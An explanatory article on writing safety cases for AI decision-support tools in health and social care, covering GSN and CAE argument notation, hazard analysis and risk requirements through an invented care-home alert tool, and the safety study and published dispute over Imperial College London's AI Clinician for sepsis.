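# Safety cases for AI decision-support tools in health and social care

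## What a safety case is and how its argument is written

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways in the United Kingdom have written safety cases for decades, and England's health service now expects them for health software. The best-known definition comes from Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's safety standard for military equipment. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's ASEMS online guidance for equipment projects, repeats the standard's wording, which requires the argument to make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for one application in one environment.

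A system described as "safe" here can still carry some risk. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) uses the more accurate phrase "acceptably safe" where the wording above has only "safe". A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a patient whose worsening condition nobody has noticed. Harm is the resulting injury, illness, distress or death. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Under current defence policy, set out in *JSP 815 Element 4* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), the people in charge of an activity must reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which the cost of a further control would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They must then decide whether they can tolerate the remaining risk, called the residual risk, which may still be high.

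The Ministry of Defence accepts an ordinary risk assessment and written procedures for simple, routine work, and reserves safety cases for systems that are too complex, novel or uncertain for a single assessment to cover. It also counts people, processes and organisational arrangements as possible parts of a system. An AI tool in a hospital or care home will usually need a safety case, because the technology is new and its effect on a patient depends on what staff do with its output. The size of the case should be proportionate to the risk. The document that people circulate and sign is, strictly, the safety case report, which summarises a larger body of argument and evidence that grows over the life of the project.

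### The tools concerned

A decision-support tool is software that gives a prediction, recommendation, alert or summary to a person who makes the decision. Such tools already do different jobs in health and social care. DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built a system that uses three-dimensional scans of the retina to recommend how urgently a patient should see a specialist. The Epic Deterioration Index, part of the American records company Epic's hospital software, scores inpatients from 0 to 100 on their risk of becoming seriously worse. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot uses the audio of a consultation to draft a summary, which the clinician corrects and signs. In social care, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives call screeners at a Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline a risk score for each referral, which they weigh when deciding whether to send an investigator.

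Treatment recommendation is the most ambitious of these jobs, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) examines one example. The AI Clinician, a proof of concept from Imperial College London, takes 48 features from the electronic record of a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each four-hour window, it recommends dose ranges for intravenous fluids and for vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. At the time, its developers had tested it only on past records, but a safety engineer could already see some of the hazards. For example, patients lose fluid in ways that no device records, so the software might recommend more fluid even when any clinician at the bedside could see that the patient already has too much.

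The clinician is supposed to catch that mistake, but cannot do so if they accept the tool's advice blindly. If they work out the right dose independently every time, they gain little from using the tool. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody can assure such a tool in isolation, because the system now includes the clinician.

### Checklists, trials and performance reports

Much of the safety paperwork that developers of AI tools already produce takes the form of a checklist. A checklist or prescriptive standard sets out what evidence to produce. A safety case also explains why that evidence, taken together, is enough for the particular system. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, illustrates the difference with DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. ("Assurance case" is the wider term for the same kind of argument about any property,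 such as security or fairness.) DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software. A manufacturer may substitute another method if it can justify it, but the guidelines do not state the rationale for their own methods, so the manufacturer has little to compare the substitute against.

Rushby also reports that no serious airliner incident had come from faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements for that software, which suggests that checklists can work. The aviation guidelines codify long experience with similar aircraft. An AI tool for a care home has no such record, and its developers cannot assume that an older list covers the ways it could fail. Similar limits apply to the documentation that AI developers have devised, such as model cards and datasheets, which describe a model or a dataset in a standard format. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, consider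 these useful but nowhere near enough, partly because teams tend to apply them after the important design decisions. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, that is now under review, draws much the same contrast between an argument that begins at the start of a project and a check-box exercise at its end.

A clinical trial addresses a narrower question than a safety case does, comparing what happens to patients with and without the tool. A good trial gives the strongest available evidence that the tool helps on average, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. If a fault harms one patient in 5,000, and a trial gives the tool to 1,000 patients, there is about an 80% chance that the fault harms none of them. An average also doesn't show which safeguard prevented harm, or whether that safeguard would still work after a software update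 or on a short-staffed night shift. Trial results belong inside a safety case, as evidence for particular claims.

A performance report gives figures such as accuracy on a test set, but does not show how a tool's technical properties affect people. According to Habli and colleagues, developers often fail to trace how a defect, such as bias in the training data, would make diagnosis less safe for patients in a minority community. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) warns that a health service may gain a false sense of safety if it relies on figures for actual outcomes without knowing whether good results came from design or luck.

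### From Windscale to health software

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. After a fire at the Windscale reactor site in 1957, engineers began to write narrative justifications of plant designs, and legislation made these compulsory in 1965. The Robens Report of 1972, a government-commissioned review of health and safety law, brought wider change. According to Rushby, its two main ideas were that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Chemical accidents at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people in 1974, and at Seveso in Italy two years later led to rules along these lines for hazardous plants. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Cullen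 thought their first purpose was to assure the operators themselves that they had been thorough, and their second was to satisfy the regulator. The railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross escalator fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing did so after 72 people died at Grenfell Tower in 2017, according to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Health software followed in 2009, when the NHS adopted two clinical risk management standards. No single disaster of this kind prompted them, and NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160* traces them to the long-recognised potential of digital products to harm patients. DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT, and its scope includes adult social care, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy health IT.

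Reportable accidents offshore fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change. This is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison. Sujan and colleagues point out that every industry that adopted safety cases was also going through large economic, organisational and technological changes, any of which could have affected the figures. Whether safety cases themselves make systems safer is disputed.

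Early safety cases often contained no explicit argument. The need for one became clear in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for safety functions, including emergency shutdown. Engineers had no good way to fit a computer into the usual narrative about the plant, so they began to state how the evidence met each safety goal. They did so in ordinary prose, and reviewers struggled with it. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument, though the argument they found was often convincing.

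### An invented example: alerts in a care home

The parts of an argument are easier to follow with an example system. The tool described below is invented and is not based on any real product or care home.

Staff at a residential care home for older people measure each resident's pulse, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and blood oxygen every morning and evening, and enter the readings on a tablet. A machine-learning model, which its maker trained on past records from other homes, compares the new readings with the resident's earlier ones and estimates the chance that the resident will deteriorate in the next 24 hours, meaning become ill enough to need a clinician the same day. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the software sends an alert to the phone of the senior carer on shift. The carer looks at the resident, repeats the readings, and decides whether to call a doctor,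 call an ambulance or keep watch. The software contacts nobody else and changes no treatment.

The main hazard is that a resident deteriorates and no alert appears. The tool's sensitivity is the proportion of deteriorations for which it raises an alert. A false alarm is an alert for a resident who is not deteriorating. Lowering the alert threshold means the tool will miss fewer deteriorations but raise more false alarms.

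### The parts of an argument and the two notations

A safety argument is a hierarchy of claims. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Authors break it down into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. They also record how each breakdown is meant to work, the setting the claims apply to, and their assumptions.

Two notations for drawing such arguments are widely used. Researchers at the University of York began developing the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body. The other notation, Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), comes from the consultancy Adelard, which describes it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*.

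| Part | In GSN | In CAE | In the care-home case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: a statement that is true or false | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | The tool misses few deteriorations |
| Strategy: how smaller claims add up to a larger one | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument | Argue over the points at which a deterioration could go unanswered |
| Context: the scope within which a claim holds | Context (round-ended box) | Text inside the claim | This home, these residents, this software version |
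| Assumption: a statement left without support on purpose | Assumption (oval marked A) | A claim without justification | Staff take readings twice a day |
| Evidence: the facts at the bottom | Solution (circle) | Evidence | The report of a test on past records |

GSN also uses an oval marked J for a justification, which explains why the author chose a particular claim or strategy. Lines with solid arrowheads run from each goal down to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads run to context, assumptions and justifications. The diagram may not contain loops, so a claim cannot end up supporting itself. Context and assumptions apply to everything below the point where the author attaches them. For example, if the top claim covers one version of the software, test results for an earlier version cannot be used as evidence unless somebody also shows that the difference between the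 versions does not matter.

In GSN, a goal must be a full sentence, while a solution must be a noun phrase, because a solution only refers to evidence and is not itself a claim. An author who cites a validation report must therefore also write down the claim it is meant to support, and a reviewer can then check whether it does. The same report could be cited for "the maker has finished validation" or "the tool detects most deteriorations", but only the second claim has much to do with residents.

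CAE differs from GSN mainly in emphasis, and for most purposes the choice between them matters little. CAE's arrows run from evidence up to claims, the reverse of GSN's. Rushby finds that CAE users put more effort into the written justification of each step, while GSN users rely more on the shape of the whole diagram. Adelard lets authors leave out the argument node where a step is obvious to the intended readers. CAE also has a set of standard building blocks. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes on self-driving vehicles, each block can carry side claims that justify the step from the smaller claims to the larger.

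Both draw on the work of Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher who sought to describe how people argue in practice, outside textbook logic. In his model, an argument has a claim, grounds for it, and a warrant, which is the reasoning that connects the two. *The Toulmin Model of Argumentation* lists three further, optional parts: backing for the warrant, a qualifier that states the degree of certainty, and a rebuttal that anticipates objections. Goals, solutions and strategies in GSN correspond roughly to claim, grounds and warrant. GSN's core symbols include none for a qualifier or rebuttal, so a basic diagram presents the lower claims as sufficient to establish the upper one, without showing degrees of certainty or objections. The 2021 version of the standard partly addresses this with optional extensions for recording confidence and counter-arguments.

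Rushby regards Toulmin's influence as unfortunate. Toulmin had in mind disputes in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where the parties may not agree even on their premises, and his scheme gives up the separation between an argument's form and its subject matter that makes logic useful. Rushby accepts that a safety argument cannot be a proof, because nobody can test every circumstance and the evidence can only make the conclusion likely. But he wants reviewers to ask separately whether the top claim would follow if all the lower claims were true, and whether the lower claims are true. This seems right for AI tools, where impressive test results can easily distract reviewers from a gap in the reasoning. Neither notation closes such a gap by itself. The SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true, though the diagram does make it easier to challenge.

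### The care-home argument written out

Burr and Leslie set out a six-step method, originally from Tim Kelly's doctoral work at York, for building a GSN argument. The writer states the goal, defines the terms and setting it depends on, chooses a strategy, states the basis for that strategy, uses it to break the goal into smaller goals, and repeats the process until evidence can support each smaller goal. For the care-home tool, a first pass might produce the following.

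- Top claim: the alert tool is acceptably safe for care staff to use in this home.
  - Context: one named version of the software; older people in long-term residential care; readings every morning and evening; a senior carer on every shift.
  - Strategy: argue over the points at which a deterioration could go unanswered.
  - Assumption: an unanswered deterioration is the only serious hazard.
  - Claim 1: the tool misses few deteriorations.
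    - Evidence: sensitivity on records from homes that supplied no training data, with its statistical uncertainty; a count of late, missing or mistyped readings in this home.
  - Claim 2: staff act on alerts, and they catch some of the deteriorations that the tool misses.
    - Evidence: times from alert to bedside check during a pilot; the number of false alarms per shift; cases in which staff raised concern without an alert; training and staffing records.
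  - Claim 3: the home and the maker monitor the tool's performance and respond if it falls.
    - Evidence: a monitoring plan that names who is responsible and what result triggers action; regular comparison of alerts with hospital admissions and deaths; a rehearsal of switching the tool off and returning to manual checks.

The first claim is the one a performance report would address. The author still has to replace "few" with a number and explain why that number is low enough for these residents. The supporting evidence can only be statistical. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with the engineering for which safety cases were first developed, where designers work from precise specifications and the same input gives the same output. A team could check such a design against its specification. No specification defines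 which combinations of pulse and temperature mean that a resident is about to fall ill. The model learned its rule from data, and its developers find out how good the rule is by testing it.

The second claim contains two statements that need separate support. Evidence that staff respond promptly to alerts does not show what happens to residents for whom no alert appeared. To show that staff catch some of the misses, the home would have to find the residents who deteriorated without an alert and establish whether anyone noticed in time. If the safety document said only, in a single sentence, that staff remain responsible for residents' care, readers would not see that the two statements need separate support.

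Claim 3 is about the future, whereas Claims 1 and 2 describe the tool and the home at the time of testing. After testing, residents arrive with different illnesses, staff leave, and the maker may update the model. Lee and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an application depends on a large language model (a text-generating AI system) from another company, which may alter it without notice. The care-home tool uses no such model, but its argument would still become outdated if nobody checked for changes.

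The assumption is the weakest line in the outline. The SCSC uses a similar one, that all credible hazards have been identified, as an example of an assumption in GSN. In the care home, the outline's assumption is almost certainly false. A false alarm can send a frail resident to hospital unnecessarily. Staff who trust the tool may also check less often on residents for whom it has raised no alert, which would weaken a protection the home already had. The sensitivity figure would not reflect either problem. Before anyone could accept the top claim, the author would have to replace the assumption with a list of hazards, a reason to believe the list is reasonably complete, and an argument for each hazard.

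## From hazards in care to requirements that can be tested

The outline argument for the care-home tool was based on the assumption that an unanswered deterioration was the only serious hazard. To replace that assumption, a team writes down how staff actually deliver care, looks for ways each step could harm a resident, traces the causes and decides on controls. Some controls become safety requirements, which are testable conditions that the tool or its users must meet. "The tool misses few deteriorations" is not yet a requirement, because no test result would clearly show it to be false.

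### Finding the hazards

The team starts with the care pathway because an error in a model's output causes harm only by affecting what somebody does. In the care home, the pathway runs from the carer's readings to the senior carer's decision about whether to call for help. Analysts can search its steps for hazards in several ways.

The best-known method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry. Engineers take each flow through a plant and apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) describes SHARD, an adaptation for software that uses the guidewords omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. "Commission" means that something happens when nobody intended it. The guidewords might produce this list for the care-home alert.

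| Guideword | What could happen | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A resident deteriorates and no alert appears | Treatment starts too late |
| Commission | An alert appears for a resident who is well | A needless trip to hospital; staff start to ignore alerts |
| Early | An alert appears long before there is anything to see | The carer finds nothing wrong and dismisses the next alert too |
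| Late | An alert appears after the resident has collapsed | Treatment starts too late |
| Incorrect | The alert names the wrong resident | The carer checks a well resident while a sick one waits |

A structured what-if session is quicker and looser. A facilitator asks people who know the work questions such as "What if the wifi fails during the evening round?" or "What if the senior carer tonight is from an agency and has never seen an alert?" The results depend heavily on who takes part.

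System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is useful for accidents in which every component works as designed. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. For each action a controller can take, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller did not take it, took it when it was unsafe, took it at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or carried on too long. For example, if the action is the senior carer's evening check on residents, an STPA should identify the case in which the carer skips a resident because no alert has appeared. A HAZOP of the software could easily miss this case, because the information flows as the designers intended.

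No method can show that a list of hazards is complete, so it makes sense to use more than one. Analysts should also consider incorrect use. Harrison, Maple and colleagues (2024), in *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions*, point out that ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, covers foreseeable misuse. In the care home, for example, a carer might re-enter the morning's readings in the evening to save time.

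*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) works through the whole process for a model that recommends vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis. In the paper's pathway, a doctor chooses a dose, then sees the model's recommendation, then makes a final decision, and a nurse gives the drug. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant applied the SHARD guidewords and found six hazards: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change between two doses, and a delay. They left out "early" because clinical research has not settled whether earlier treatment is better.

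They then worked backwards from the hazards at the bedside to their causes. For a sudden change of dose they listed 19, including a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error, a doctor who accepts bad advice, unsuitable training data and another patient's test results. Only five of the 19 concerned the design and training of the model, so examining the model alone would have missed most of them. Six arose while the nurse was giving the drug, yet their team did not include a nurse.

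Analysts can check such a list with other methods. A fault tree works back from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could produce it, while failure modes and effects analysis works forward from one failed component to its consequences. Jia recommends working in both directions, since each can reveal problems the other misses.

### Hazard logs and risk scores

The team records its findings in a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes, its controls and an estimate of its risk. Most teams estimate the risk with a matrix of severity against likelihood. England's clinical risk standards use five levels of each. The team scores a hazard before and after adding new controls, and the later score is an estimate of the residual risk.

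A very high risk score normally rules a tool out, and a very low one needs no further work. For scores in between, the team must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which means justifying each control it leaves out. For example, if the hazard is a needless trip to hospital, one control is for the senior carer to repeat the readings before calling an ambulance. The home could hardly call the few minutes this takes disproportionate. A wrist monitor for every resident might catch more deteriorations, but it would also cost more, bother some residents and raise more false alarms, so reasonable people could disagree about whether to leave it out.

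The likelihood in the matrix should be the likelihood of harm, not of a software error. Harrison and colleagues include both people's exposure to the hazard and their chance of avoiding the harm. The likelihood of harm from a missed alert depends on how often residents deteriorate, how often the tool misses the deterioration, how often staff miss it too, and how often the delay causes harm. The home's records may show the first of these, but nobody can look up how often the tool will miss a deterioration.

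A maker of infusion pumps can count failures among thousands of identical pumps, but a trained model's error rate depends on the people it is used on. The same software might miss 3% of deteriorations in one home and 15% in another, where many residents take beta blockers, drugs that slow the pulse and so hide a warning sign. In their hazard table, Jia and colleagues gave the sudden change of dose a severity but no likelihood, although they describe risk as a combination of the two. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, avoids the problem by having makers assume that the software will fail and classify it by the severity of the result. That works less well for a trained model, because every such model makes errors and the safety of residents depends on how many.

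If a team simply enters "low" in the likelihood column, the entry is a guess that looks like a measurement. It is better to decide how much harm the team could tolerate, work back to the highest error rate consistent with that, and make that rate a requirement. A test can then show whether the tool meets it.

### A limit for the care-home tool

Suppose that a company uses the alert tool in all its homes, and that residents deteriorate 1,000 times a year across the group. Staff catch half of the deteriorations that the tool misses. The company has decided that at most 25 a year may go uncaught. If *m* is the proportion that the tool misses, then

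1,000 × *m* × 0.5 ≤ 25, so *m* ≤ 0.05.

The tool may therefore miss at most 5% of deteriorations, or 50 a year, of which staff catch 25. The requirement could read: "For residents in long-term care whose readings staff take every morning and evening, the tool shall raise an alert in the 24 hours before at least 95% of deteriorations." A test of this requirement must include enough deteriorations to rule out a miss rate above 5%.

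The figure of 25 is a decision about what is tolerable, and a named person should be responsible for it. It also needs to be compared with the number of deteriorations staff missed before the tool was introduced. If they missed 60 a year, 25 would be a large improvement, but if they missed 15, the tool could meet its requirement while residents became less safe.

Staff may also catch fewer than half of the tool's misses, because these are likely to be subtle deteriorations that people find hard to spot too. The limit falls from 5% to 3.3% if staff catch only a quarter of the misses, and to 2.5% if they catch none.

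The calculation also assumes that staff act on every alert. If they fail to act on 2% of correct alerts, about 20 deteriorations a year would go unanswered despite an alert. That leaves room for only five more, so the tool could miss only about 1% of deteriorations. This small lapse by staff makes the requirement on the software five times stricter, so the requirements for staff and software cannot be set separately.

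Finally, the requirement is useless without a limit on false alarms, because a tool could meet it by raising an alert for every resident after every reading.

### A requirement without a number

Jia and colleagues' main requirement was instead that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". Five supporting requirements covered the model's inputs, reward, training penalties and tuning, and the choice of patients. The model used reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. It did the same job as Imperial College London's AI Clinician, but other researchers had designed it.

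Jia and colleagues built a version of the model to meet the five supporting requirements and tested it on the records of 2,160 patients. They counted a change as sudden if the dose rose or fell by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute in one step, which in practice meant a jump between no drug and the highest dose. Clinicians had made such a change for 3% of patients, while the model recommended one for 35%. The supporting requirements described how to build the model, but meeting them had not made its recommendations safe, and it took a direct test of the hazard to show this.

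The researchers then gave the model the latest change in dose as an extra input and penalised large jumps during training. The figure fell to 8%, and they judged that the model now met the main requirement. This big improvement came directly from the hazard analysis. But 8% is still almost three times the clinicians' rate, and whether it counts as "close" is a matter of opinion. If the team had set a limit of 4% in advance, the retrained model would have failed.

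### Unsafe decisions by the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied a similar approach to the AI Clinician itself. Their team, which included three of the system's developers and two safety engineers from the University of York, followed parts of AMLAS, York's method for arguing that a trained model is safe.

The AI Clinician also uses reinforcement learning. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to its advice, explains that the software sorts patients into 750 states and selects one of 25 treatments for each state. Each treatment combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluids with one of five dose levels of vasopressors. During training, the original model received a reward when a patient survived for 90 days and a penalty when the patient died. According to the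 University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Jia noticed that the system had no fixed rule to stop it recommending an obviously dangerous dose.

The best dose in sepsis is often unknown, but clinicians can agree that some doses are bad. The team drew on expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous scenarios, in which a patient receives far too little or far too much of a drug. They used mean arterial pressure, which is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, and central venous pressure, which is measured in a large vein near the heart and is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are measured in millimetres of mercury. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, and contained 984,269 decision points.

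| Scenario | Patient's condition | Dose counted as unsafe | Times the condition arose | Times clinicians gave that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluids at 20 mL/hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Arterial pressure 55 or below, venous pressure 5 or below | No fluids | 661 | 356 (54%) |
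| D | Arterial pressure 75 or above, venous pressure 15 or above, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose (over 240 mL/hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Untreated low blood pressure can damage organs. Very high pressure can cause bleeding or a stroke, and too much fluid can also lead to organ failure. Since doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, the team repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds. In every scenario except C, the original AI Clinician recommended the unsafe dose significantly less often than clinicians had given it. Scenario C was so rare that, at the threshold in the table, the test could not have detected a difference smaller than about five percentage points.

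The team then added a 30-point penalty to the reward for every decision in the training records that matched one of the scenarios, and trained a new model. They found by trial and error that 30 points was the amount needed to change the model's behaviour. The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly because the penalty discouraged it from leaving low blood pressure untreated.

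Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions, or 2.2% of the total. The original model recommended 20,079, and the retrained model 18,929, or 1.9%. The retrained model's count is 12% below the clinicians' and 6% below the original model's. (The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Some decisions match two scenarios at once, which could explain the gap.)

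### What the comparison supports

In a safety case, these results could support the claim that, on one hospital's past records, the retrained model recommends four kinds of dangerous dose less often than clinicians gave them. The gain is small in absolute terms, about one fewer unsafe decision in every 380. Nearly 19,000 unsafe decisions remain, because a penalty makes a model less likely to choose a dose but does not prevent it. A separate rule that blocked all such doses would have reduced the number to zero. The best reason not to add one is that some of these doses may be right for particular patients, which is also the main difficulty in interpreting the counts.

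Festor and colleagues found that clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and suggest that some did so deliberately. The team had tried to exclude patients who were near the end of life and no longer receiving full treatment, but some probably remained. Doctors may also give vasopressors to patients with one type of bleeding around the brain to keep their blood pressure unusually high. Clinicians at the bedside know about such reasons, but the records may not include them. The model's count could therefore be lower partly because it doesn't account for good reasons for an unusual dose. Untreated low blood pressure accounts for nearly three-quarters of the clinicians' total, so the overall comparison depends mostly on a scenario in which the label "unsafe" is open to doubt.

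Experts chose the scenarios, and only from those that could be identified in the records. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may look arbitrary, and they name hazards they did not cover, such as giving a rapid dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure or fluid on the lungs. They also did not check whether patients who received "unsafe" doses fared worse than similar patients who did not. Without that comparison, we cannot conclude from a lower count of unsafe decisions that patients would come to less harm.

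The totals also come from the same records that were used to train the new model to avoid these decisions. A fairer test would use patients whose records were not used in training, preferably from another hospital. The change of reward may not explain the whole improvement, because the team also changed the training algorithm, from policy iteration in the 2018 version to Q-learning.

The significance test has a further problem. For each scenario, the team calculated

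*z* = (*p*<sub>AI</sub> − *p*<sub>clinicians</sub>) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*),

where *p*<sub>AI</sub> and *p*<sub>clinicians</sub> are the proportions of unsafe decisions, *p* is their average and *N* is the number of times the condition arose. This formula is for two separate samples of independent decisions. Here the model and the clinicians faced the same patients at the same moments, so their decisions come in pairs. If they tended to go wrong on the same patients, ignoring the pairs would make the test too cautious. The records also contain many decisions about each patient. Someone whose blood pressure stays low for a day contributes a string of nearly identical decisions, and counting them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nobody can tell which error is larger without reanalysing the data patient by patient.

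### The dispute over the original model

The 2018 paper that introduced the AI Clinician attracted criticism well before this safety study. The system's developers had estimated that its treatments were better than the clinicians' own. No patient had been treated on its advice, so they estimated its results from records of clinicians' treatment decisions. They used importance sampling, which gives most weight to cases in which the clinicians chose the same doses as the model.

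In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued that this method favours the model in the hardest cases. If a very ill patient died despite full treatment, the death counted against the clinicians but hardly counted against a model that would have treated the patient differently. They also pointed out that in most of the 500 versions of the model built for the 2018 paper, a policy of giving no drugs to anybody scored higher than the clinicians.

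Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug policy scored well because the method could judge it only on patients who had received no drugs, and those were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit similarly, since it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. This explains the high score, but it also confirms that the method can rate a terrible policy highly. They also reported that in 237 of the 750 patient states, 5% of clinicians or fewer had chosen the treatment that the model preferred. The records therefore contain little evidence about what that treatment does in those states.

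The later safety study used a similar estimate to argue that the 30-point penalty had reduced performance only slightly. It gave the original model a value of 99.5, the retrained model 90 and the clinicians 0. Jeter and colleagues describe a scale for the original system on which survival counts as +100 and death as −100. If the safety study used the same scale, about half of the clinicians' patients died, and almost none would have died under the original model. Neither figure is believable. Komorowski and colleagues put the actual death rate in the 2018 data at 22.5%. The values are poor evidence that either model would save lives, so they cannot show that the safety changes left performance intact.

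Jeter and colleagues also objected that the model receives patient data in four-hour summaries. Blood pressure can collapse and recover with treatment within that time. The summary would then show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and the model might learn to recommend the drug for patients who do not need it. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and described it as a compromise with the available data.

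The critics' most alarming example came from their own version of the AI Clinician, trained on 5,366 patients with one-hour summaries. It recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that this was a different model and that one selected patient is weak evidence. The safety study later found that the AI Clinician itself left very low pressure untreated less often than clinicians did. This is only mildly reassuring, because clinicians left it untreated more than half the time.

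### The system since 2018

Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician should not yet guide treatment. Its developers wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They have since moved it towards clinical use in stages. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, which received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022, set out a trial in "shadow mode" at two NHS trusts. The software would process patients' records without showing its advice to the clinicians on duty.

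The team also tested how doctors respond to bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. The doctors said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe ones extreme. The experiment therefore shows that doctors can catch many gross errors, but it does not show how often the AI Clinician makes them or whether doctors would catch subtler ones.

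The next stage, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to run the system in real time beside patients in four intensive care units, in preparation for a large randomised trial. It was due to finish in June 2023. The registry entry, last updated by Imperial in February 2023, now gives the study's status as "unknown". *New AI-based system to help treat paediatric patients in intensive care* (2025), from the research funder Rosetrees, describes work by Imperial and a Californian hospital to train a version for children. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, lists prospective evaluation among the things such systems still need before hospitals use them.

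## Argument patterns for the care system and the trained model

The engineers who examined the AI Clinician based the structure of their argument on parts of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which comes with a set of argument patterns. A pattern is a safety argument with the particulars left blank. In GSN, curly brackets mark the blanks. To apply the AMLAS claim "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment" to the care-home tool, the safety case's author names the model and attaches the requirements and a description of the home. A small diamond marks any claim that the author still has to support.

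Argument patterns save effort and spread good practice. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, warn that reusing an old argument can be dangerous, since it may not suit the new system. Patterns reduce this danger by replacing the old system's details with blanks, but they do not remove it. Burr and Leslie point out that people usually derive a pattern from a group of similar cases, so a pattern for the security of financial software would differ greatly from one for the safety of a medical device. They suggest that a pattern should come with notes on its purpose, scope and pitfalls.

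AI tools need their own argument patterns because the older ones follow the steps of ordinary software development, from requirements through design to testing, and rely on the documents from each step. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) contrasts this process with machine learning, where developers go back and forth between managing data, choosing an algorithm, training and testing. The care-home tool has no design document to cite, so its safety argument has to cover the data and the training instead.

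### The argument behind a retinal scan

An early attempt at such a pattern started from DeepMind and Moorfields' system for retinal scans. One neural network turns the scan into a map of the tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. The developers' research paper implicitly argued that the system does about as well as specialists, so it is good enough to help them. Picardi and Habli (2019), in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, wrote an assurance case for the system to clarify the scope and structure of this argument and find its sources of uncertainty. They saw a need for a pattern that would make developers explain the clinical context as well as show that a model meets or beats a performance target.

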